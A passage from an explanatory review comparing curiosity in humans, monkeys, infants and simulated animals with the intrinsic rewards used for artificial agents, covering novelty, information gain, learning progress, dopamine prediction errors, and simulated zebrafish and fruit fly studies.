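In the supplementary materials, Modirshanechi and colleagues also compare people with agents in the same environment. They removed the money, gave each agent perfect memory and simulated 500 agents for each reward. Agents that sought information gain were the fastest to first find the goal, taking a median of 57 actions, compared with 68 for novelty, 74 for surprise and 236 for random choice. Over the next four rounds, the information-gain agents spent less and less time in the random region, while the novelty and surprise agents spent more and more. By the last round,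 over half of the surprise agents failed to leave the region within 3,000 actions.

People with the 2-franc goal fell in between, as their searches became neither shorter nor longer. The novelty agents reproduced this pattern only after the researchers gave them a money reward and imperfect memory and fitted them to human choices. This supports novelty as part of an explanation, but it doesn't show that people behave like agents that seek only novelty. The models have up to 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe them as summaries of behaviour, without claiming that they reflect the true cognitive process.

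The design also let people keep finding pictures they had never seen. After 50 random moves in the region, a person would have seen only about 32 of its 50 pictures on average, and the typical search took fewer than 100 actions in total. The researchers compare this to changing television channels or scrolling through videos on social media. The experiment does not show whether people would keep watching grey static, or whether they would stay in the region once all its pictures were familiar.

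### Whether progress and novelty compete

Modirshanechi and colleagues expect their conclusion about information gain to cover learning progress too, because both rewards normally disappear once an agent has learned what it can. If they are right, their result conflicts with that of Ten and colleagues. But in the monster game, luck keeps the absolute measure of learning progress at about 0.14 on the random family. If people kept returning to something random, that would be evidence against a reward for information gain, but they might still earn a reward by that measure.

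The measure also doesn't transfer directly from one experiment to the other, because participants in the search for money never guessed which picture would come next and so had no percentage correct that could rise or fall. A researcher could calculate progress from a model's predictions instead. That reward would fade in the random region, much as information gain does, so novelty would probably still explain people's choices better, but nobody has shown this for the human data.

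Each model comparison left out the other study's main candidate. Modirshanechi and colleagues included neither the percentage correct nor a measure of progress based on success. Ten and colleagues did not test information gain, and they left familiarity, the reverse of novelty, out of their main model. They argue that familiarity in their task depends only on past choices, so using it to explain later choices would be circular. A person who keeps choosing the same family makes it familiar, and a model can use that habit to predict the next choice without explaining how the habit began. When they added familiarity, the percentage correct and progress still helped to predict choices.

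The hide-and-seek studies tested novelty and progress together, and both predicted which character people chose next. This is the best evidence that both can guide exploration at the same time, though it depends on a measure of expected progress that may partly reflect surprise. Ten and colleagues use absolute progress, while Poli and colleagues use signed progress. When someone who seeks progress starts doing much worse at an activity, the absolute measure predicts that they will stay with it, and the signed measure predicts that they will leave. Neither team reports comparing the two definitions on its own data.

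The layout of the search for money may also have favoured novelty. The route to the goal was a single line, although it had a large random region attached, and single-line layouts favoured novelty in simulations by Gruaz and colleagues. The success of novelty in that search may therefore not carry over to places with many side branches.

People's attraction to randomness also seems to depend largely on what they expect to find. Ten and colleagues' participants spent extra time on the random family of monsters when instructed to learn about all four families. Modirshanechi and colleagues' participants spent the most time in the random region when they knew that better prizes existed somewhere. Without such a reason, people chose the random monsters about as often as they would have by chance, and they liked the most scattered hide-and-seek character least. This pattern fits Dubey and Griffiths's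 proposal that curiosity depends partly on how useful the knowledge is likely to be.

The people who had already found the 4-franc goal are the main exception, because they had nothing more to gain and some of them explored the random region anyway. The analysis included only 17 of them, and they explored less than the people who could still hope for a better prize. They also had to find a goal only five times and faced no penalty for extra clicks, so a detour only took more time. Modirshanechi and colleagues caution that searching for money may work differently from exploring without any reward. Repeating the experiment without prizes, and letting people stop whenever they liked, would show how long novelty alone can hold people's interest.

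## Curiosity in the brain's reward system, compared with engineered rewards

Researchers can rarely tell from people's choices whether their brains treat novelty, information gain or learning progress as rewarding, because the same option often offers the most of all three. Recordings of brain activity might distinguish them. Most of this research concerns dopamine, a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release in larger amounts when an animal gets more reward than it expected.

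### Two kinds of prediction error

The dopamine neurons lie in two neighbouring areas of the midbrain and send signals to the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. According to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023), Wolfram Schultz and colleagues first found in monkeys that some of these neurons briefly fire faster after an unexpected reward. Naoshige Uchida's laboratory later supported the finding with a technique that makes dopamine neurons respond to light, so researchers can be sure which cells they are recording.

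*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) defines the reward prediction error as the reward received minus the reward predicted. Reinforcement learning uses a version that includes future rewards:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the discounted reward that the animal or agent expects from state s, and s′ is the next state. Suppose discounting is negligible and a monkey unexpectedly gets a drop of juice worth 1. The error is 1. Once the monkey has learned that a light always comes before the juice, the error is 1 when the light comes on and 0 when the juice arrives. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −1, and the neurons fire less than usual.

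*Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) reports that dopamine neurons signal when a reward is better or worse than predicted. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* adds that their responses to a reward shrink steadily as it becomes more predictable, although in one earlier experiment 12% of the neurons still responded to fully predicted rewards.

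Unlike a reward prediction error, the sensory prediction error in artificial curiosity is never negative and doesn't depend on whether the observation was good or bad for the agent. Television static, for example, produces a large sensory error but no reward prediction error in an animal that neither expects nor gets a reward from it.

A curious agent can have both sensory and reward prediction errors. Suppose its reward is its sensory error, which stays at 0.25 per step in front of the television. It learns to expect a discounted total of 25, so its reward prediction error is 0.25 + 0.99 × 25 − 25 = 0, even though its predictions of the picture have not improved. A recording of reward prediction errors therefore doesn't show what the brain treats as a reward. To find out whether information is one, researchers have to offer it without changing the amount of food or drink.

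Reward predictions can depend on a model of the world. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes experiments in which an animal first sees stimulus A followed by stimulus B without reward, and later gets a reward after B alone. Dopamine neurons then respond to A, even though A was never followed by a reward. The animal must have learned that A leads to B, but the neurons' response still concerns the expected reward.

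Dopamine signals also share some complications with the rewards used in artificial agents. According to Schultz, dopamine neurons respond to a stimulus's physical salience as well as to reward, and some respond to risk or punishment. Their reward responses adjust to the standard deviation of the reward, so an extra drop of juice has a larger effect when the amount normally varies little. Random Network Distillation rescales its curiosity reward in a similar way.

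### Paying for information that changes nothing

In 2009, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka gave monkeys a choice between two targets on a screen. Whichever target a monkey chose, it got either a large or a small drink of water a few seconds later. After one target, a symbol showed how large the drink would be, while the symbol after the other was random. Knowing the size in advance didn't change the drink, so an agent that maximised only water would have had no preference. The monkeys came to prefer the informative target, and dopamine neurons that responded to the prospect of a large drink also responded more strongly to the prospect of information.

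The review *To know or not to know?* (2024) cites similar evidence from humans and reports that individual neurons in the neocortex also represent the value of information. Humans and monkeys want information more when they are more uncertain, and value it more when it comes earlier.

But once the monkeys knew what the symbols meant, they had little left to learn about how the task worked. If large and small drinks were equally likely, each informative symbol still gave them one bit of information about the coming drink, and on the next trial they were uncertain again. A reward for learning progress would therefore have faded, while a reward for changes in beliefs about the current situation, like the one Tinker and colleagues gave their robots, could have continued indefinitely.

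*The value of what's to come* (2020) proposes another explanation, which doesn't involve curiosity: people like advance information because good news gives them something to look forward to. In brain scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, tracked the pleasure of anticipation that the researchers' model predicted during a wait. Activity in the midbrain reflected sudden changes in the expected value of both the reward and the anticipation. The hippocampus, important for memory, responded to surprise, and its activity varied with activity in the other two areas.

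A monkey that learns early that a large drink is coming could enjoy the wait, and earlier news would give it longer to do so. Its preference for early information could therefore come from either this enjoyment or curiosity. Trivia questions are a better test of curiosity because no drink follows the answer.

Min Jeong Kang and colleagues (2009) scanned people's brains as they read trivia questions, rated their curiosity and then saw the answers. The caudate, part of the striatum, was more active for questions people were more curious about. People were most curious when they were moderately confident that they knew the answer. In further experiments, people remembered surprising answers better if they had been curious about them, and were more willing to spend limited tokens or time to get the answers they were curious about.

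Matthias Gruber and colleagues (2014) showed people a photograph of a stranger's face while they waited for the answer to a question. During the wait, activity in the midbrain and the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, was higher for questions that had made people curious. People later remembered the answers to these questions better. They also remembered the accompanying faces slightly better, although the faces were unrelated to the questions. Curiosity therefore seems to put the brain in a state that helps it store whatever it encounters at the time, while most engineered rewards affect only what the agent does next.

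These scans measured changes in blood oxygen, not dopamine, and the same areas become active when people expect money. The scans show that curiosity involves the reward system, but not that the same neurons respond to both curiosity and expected money. The trivia experiments also can't separate information gain from learning progress, because each answer takes a person from not knowing to knowing in a single step, which leaves no learning curve to measure.

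Novelty can also act as a reward. *Seeking motivation and reward* defines a reward as anything that prompts an animal to approach and reinforces that behaviour, and it lists novel stimuli alongside food and water. By this definition, an animal's behaviour is enough to show that novelty is rewarding. The definition does not settle whether novelty attracts the animal for its own sake or because the animal can usually learn something from new things.

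### The missing signal for learning progress

None of these recordings shows a signal for learning progress itself. The monkeys' neurons responded to the prospect of information about a reward, and people's brain activity varied with their curiosity or anticipation. Sayalı and colleagues found a link between absolute learning progress and pupil size, but this is only indirect evidence about the brain, because pupils also widen with effort and arousal. As of 2024, it was still unknown whether any brain activity correlates with absolute learning progress.

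*Curiosity and the dynamics of optimal exploration* (Poli, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2024) compares how uncertainty, information gain and learning progress change over time. These differences suggest how recordings of dopamine activity could separate the three. For example, a monkey could practise two guessing games equally often, each with its own cue, and get the same drink whether it guesses right or wrong. In one game, its success rate has risen from 50% to 70%. In the other, which is partly random, it has been 70% from the start. The two cues are then equally familiar, leave the monkey equally unsure about its next guess and predict the same amount to drink, so they differ only in recent progress. A stronger dopamine response to the first cue, across many pairs of games, would be good evidence that the brain rewards progress.

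### A simulated zebrafish

Researchers can also build a reward into an artificial animal and see whether the animal resembles a real one. Larval zebrafish are well suited to this because they are transparent, so researchers can record activity throughout the brain while the fish behaves.

Mu and colleagues (2019) held a fish's head in place and showed it moving stripes, as if a current were carrying it backwards. Normally, swimming changes how the stripes move. When the researchers removed this effect, the fish alternated between trying to swim and giving up for a while. Neurons that release noradrenaline signalled the failed attempts, and astrocytes, which are brain cells but not neurons, accumulated these signals. When enough had accumulated, the astrocytes activated other neurons that stopped the fish from swimming.

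Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, reproduced the cycle in a simulated fish with five movable joints. Their reward, 3M-Progress, works like this:

1. The fish first learns to swim freely to a target and then rest. A world model learns how its movements change what it sees, and the researchers freeze this model to serve as an innate memory.
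2. They fix the fish's head in place. A new world model gradually learns that swimming no longer has any effect.
3. At each step, both models predict the next observation. The squared distance between their predictions is the mismatch, ε.
4. The fish keeps a running average of the mismatch, ε̂, and receives the reward

r_int = |ε̂ − ε| − λ‖a‖²

The second term is a penalty for effort, where a is the force of the fish's movements and λ is a weight.

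When the fish swims, the innate memory predicts that the stripes will respond and the new model predicts that they won't, so the mismatch is large. When it rests, the models agree. Suppose the mismatch is 1 during swimming and 0 during rest, and the running average keeps 99% of its previous value at each step. (The formula in the paper gives the newest mismatch a weight of 99% instead, which would leave the average almost no memory. This doesn't fit the slow accumulation that the researchers describe, so they probably meant the reverse.)

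Leaving out the effort penalty, the first step of swimming earns a reward of 0.99. After a hundred steps, the average has risen to about 0.63 and the reward has fallen to 0.37. If the fish then stops, the mismatch drops to 0 while the average is still about 0.63, so the reward rises to 0.63. The fish therefore does better by alternating between swimming and stopping, as the researchers intended. With absolute learning progress, the same feature of the formula lets an agent earn rewards by forgetting and relearning.

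The innate memory never changes, unlike the older model in γ-Progress, so the mismatch continues after the new model has learned everything it can. The method rewards changes in how far the world departs from an innate expectation, rather than the learning progress its name suggests.

The simulated fish switched between swimming and resting by 10 million training steps. Fish with other rewards, including ICM, RND, disagreement and γ-Progress, settled into constant swimming or constant rest.

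Keller and colleagues also compared the agent's network with recordings of about 130,000 neurons and 130,000 astrocytes. They matched each recorded cell to the one artificial unit whose activity correlated with it best. Around the moments when the fish gave up, the agent captured nearly all the variation that a model could be expected to explain. SensorimotorAI's *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)* (2026) describes the standard behind such comparisons, which requires a model to match both behaviour and internal activity. Of all the models the researchers tested, 3M-Progress did best on both.

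This agreement is partly a result of the design. Keller and colleagues describe the mismatch as functionally equivalent to the signal from the noradrenaline neurons, and the running average as equivalent to the astrocytes. They also averaged the recordings around the moments when fish changed their behaviour, and many cells can look alike in such averages because their activity simply rises or falls. Only 3M-Progress had a memory of swimming freely, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the memory from that of the formula. The version of γ-Progress they tested compared models about 100 updates apart, whereas Kim and colleagues used about 2,000. The study is good evidence that an innate expectation and a slow accumulator can produce the cycle, but it doesn't show that zebrafish seek learning progress.

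### Twenty rewards for a fruit fly

In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, an overlapping team (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider choice of rewards on a simulated fruit fly. They trained one policy for each of 20 intrinsic rewards, including γ-Progress. Every tenth of a second, each policy chose one of seven actions, such as walking forward, turning left or grooming. They then compared the agents with nine real flies that had walked on a ball in darkness. In the real flies, activity in one small brain region had predicted the direction of a turn about 8 to 15 seconds in advance.

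Nine of the 20 rewards produced agents that never turned, or turned in only one direction, during some or all of the test. The best overall match was DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need"), which doesn't reward learning progress. DIAYN gives the agent a randomly chosen number to follow as a "skill", and rewards the agent when a second network can identify the number from what the agent observes. It also rewards varied actions. The agent therefore learns several distinct ways of behaving.

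| Accuracy in predicting turns | Real flies | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|
| From brain or network activity | 66.5% | 82.1% |
| From earlier movement alone | 60.5% | 74.7% |

DIAYN's turns were much more predictable than the flies', so the accuracies differ, but the ratio between the two rows is about 1.1 for both. The agent's nine skills also varied in how strongly they favoured left or right, much as the nine flies did. With γ-Progress, earlier movement predicted turns with 72.4% accuracy, but the network's activity predicted them less well than the flies' brain activity predicted theirs.

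A fly walking in the dark has little to learn about, and the agents had no sights or smells during the test either, so the experiment is informative about spontaneous movement but is a weak test of curiosity about the outside world. Still, progress-based rewards did not do best in either animal, unless 3M-Progress counts as one.

### Infants who look away when learning slows

In *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (2026), Francesco Poli and colleagues tried to link learning progress to the brain's development, starting with a study of 275 infants between 8 and 15 months old. Infobae reports that the infants watched coloured shapes whose positions followed learnable patterns, while a camera tracked their eyes. An infant tended to look away when its rate of learning fell below its own average.

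Under this rule, an infant leaves a pattern before it has learned everything it can. Suppose the infant's error on a pattern is exp(−n/10) after n shapes, and its average rate of learning is 0.02 per shape. Its current rate is 0.1·exp(−n/10), which falls below the average after about 16 shapes, when a fifth of the error remains. Ecologists use a similar rule to predict when a foraging animal will leave a berry bush. The infant's rule is simple to follow because it requires tracking only the current rate and one average, not a separate estimate of progress for every activity the infant might try.

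The team then trained thousands of artificial networks on 20 cognitive tasks. The more curious networks switched tasks when their learning fell below a threshold, while the less curious ones switched at random. Infobae reports that all the networks mastered the training tasks, but the more curious ones did better on new tasks.

The researchers also gave each network's units positions in a three-dimensional space and penalised long connections, because these take more resources to build and maintain in a real brain. The penalty alone didn't produce a particularly complex structure, but combined with curiosity it led to modules, which are groups of units with many connections inside the group and fewer to other groups. The density of connections first rose and then fell, as it does in children's brains. The team compared this curve with typical human development and estimated a simulated age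 of about 20 years for networks with both the penalty and curiosity, and about 9 years for networks without the combination. These ages describe only the pattern of connections, not how well the networks could think.

Curiosity and the physical constraints were "sufficient" to produce these features, according to the abstract reprinted in MindBlog's *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (2026). The blog's author cautions that reproducing some summary properties of brains doesn't show that infants' brains develop by the same algorithm.

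Alireza Modirshanechi, who led the study on searching for money among random pictures, told reporters that networks without curiosity might develop similar features with much more training. Poli thought this less likely because both groups had done about equally well on the training tasks. But networks that "grok" a task keep changing long after mastering their training examples, so similar scores don't rule out that networks without curiosity develop the features more slowly. Comparing learning-based switching with random switching can't show that learning is a better guide than novelty or prediction error. The infants' data consist of eye movements, so the study doesn't provide the missing brain recording of a learning-progress signal.

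### Comparing brains and engineered rewards

The table compares what is known about animals and people with the way most engineers build curiosity rewards.

| Feature | Animals and people | Engineered rewards | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of signals | Dopamine neurons combine several kinds of value, and other cells carry further signals | Usually one curiosity reward, added to the task reward | Whether novelty, information and progress have separate signals |
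| Time scale | Dopamine responses are brief, while astrocytes accumulate signals over repeated failures | A reward at every step, sometimes based on thousands of model updates | Recordings that follow a learning signal while a skill develops |
| Satiation | Predictable rewards cause smaller dopamine responses, but monkeys keep choosing advance information | Rewards for learning fade, while rewards for noise may not | Whether animals become sated with information as they do with food |
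| Social and emotional value | Eye contact and pleasant anticipation affect the value or use of information | None, unless a designer adds it | How social cues affect dopamine responses to information |
| Cost of effort | Effort can increase the response to a later reward | Often ignored, or subtracted as a penalty | Whether effort also increases the response to information |
| Response to noise | Varies with the species and the situation | Depends on the reward formula | Dopamine recordings that compare learnable and unlearnable material |

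The brain can combine different kinds of value much as an agent adds its task and curiosity rewards, but its dopamine signal depends on context in a way that a fixed weight β between two rewards does not. Matsumoto, Tian and colleagues (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner*, trained mice with an odour that predicted both a reward and something unpleasant. When rewards were scarce, the dopamine neurons' response to the odour reflected the combined value of the two, but when rewards were plentiful, the neurons also briefly fired faster after unpleasant events, which hid this signal.

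The brain and engineered rewards differ more clearly in how they treat effort. In *3M-Progress*, as in many robot controllers, forceful movements reduce the total reward. In *The cost of obtaining rewards enhances the reward prediction error signal*, Tanaka, O'Doherty and Sakagami (2019) found that monkeys' dopamine neurons responded more strongly to a reward, and to cues that predicted it, after a harder action than after an easier one. The monkeys also learned which cues predicted a reward faster when the action was harder. The experiment used ordinary rewards rather than information, but if effort had the same effect on information, people might learn more from an answer they had worked for.

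Most engineered rewards ignore who provides the information. *Eye contact may act as a learning "switch" for babies' brains* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of infants in the UK and Singapore in which eye contact seemed to help them select which words to learn, possibly by synchronising their brain activity with the speaker's. The agent in *Learning in Social Environments with Curious Neural Agents* (2020) learned about chasing, mimicry and peekaboo using γ-Progress, which would have rewarded it no more for watching a talking face than for watching an equally learnable machine.

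The evidence on whether animals avoid random noise is mixed. Keller and colleagues assume that animals don't keep returning to it, and point out that zebrafish stop swimming when the effects of their swimming become unpredictable. But Kutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which mice sought highly variable sights or sounds whether or not they were learning anything, and sometimes sought them more once they knew how to produce them. People looking for money also kept returning to a region of random pictures. A reward that makes an agent ignore all noise might therefore be a poor model of animal behavior, even if it is useful in engineering.
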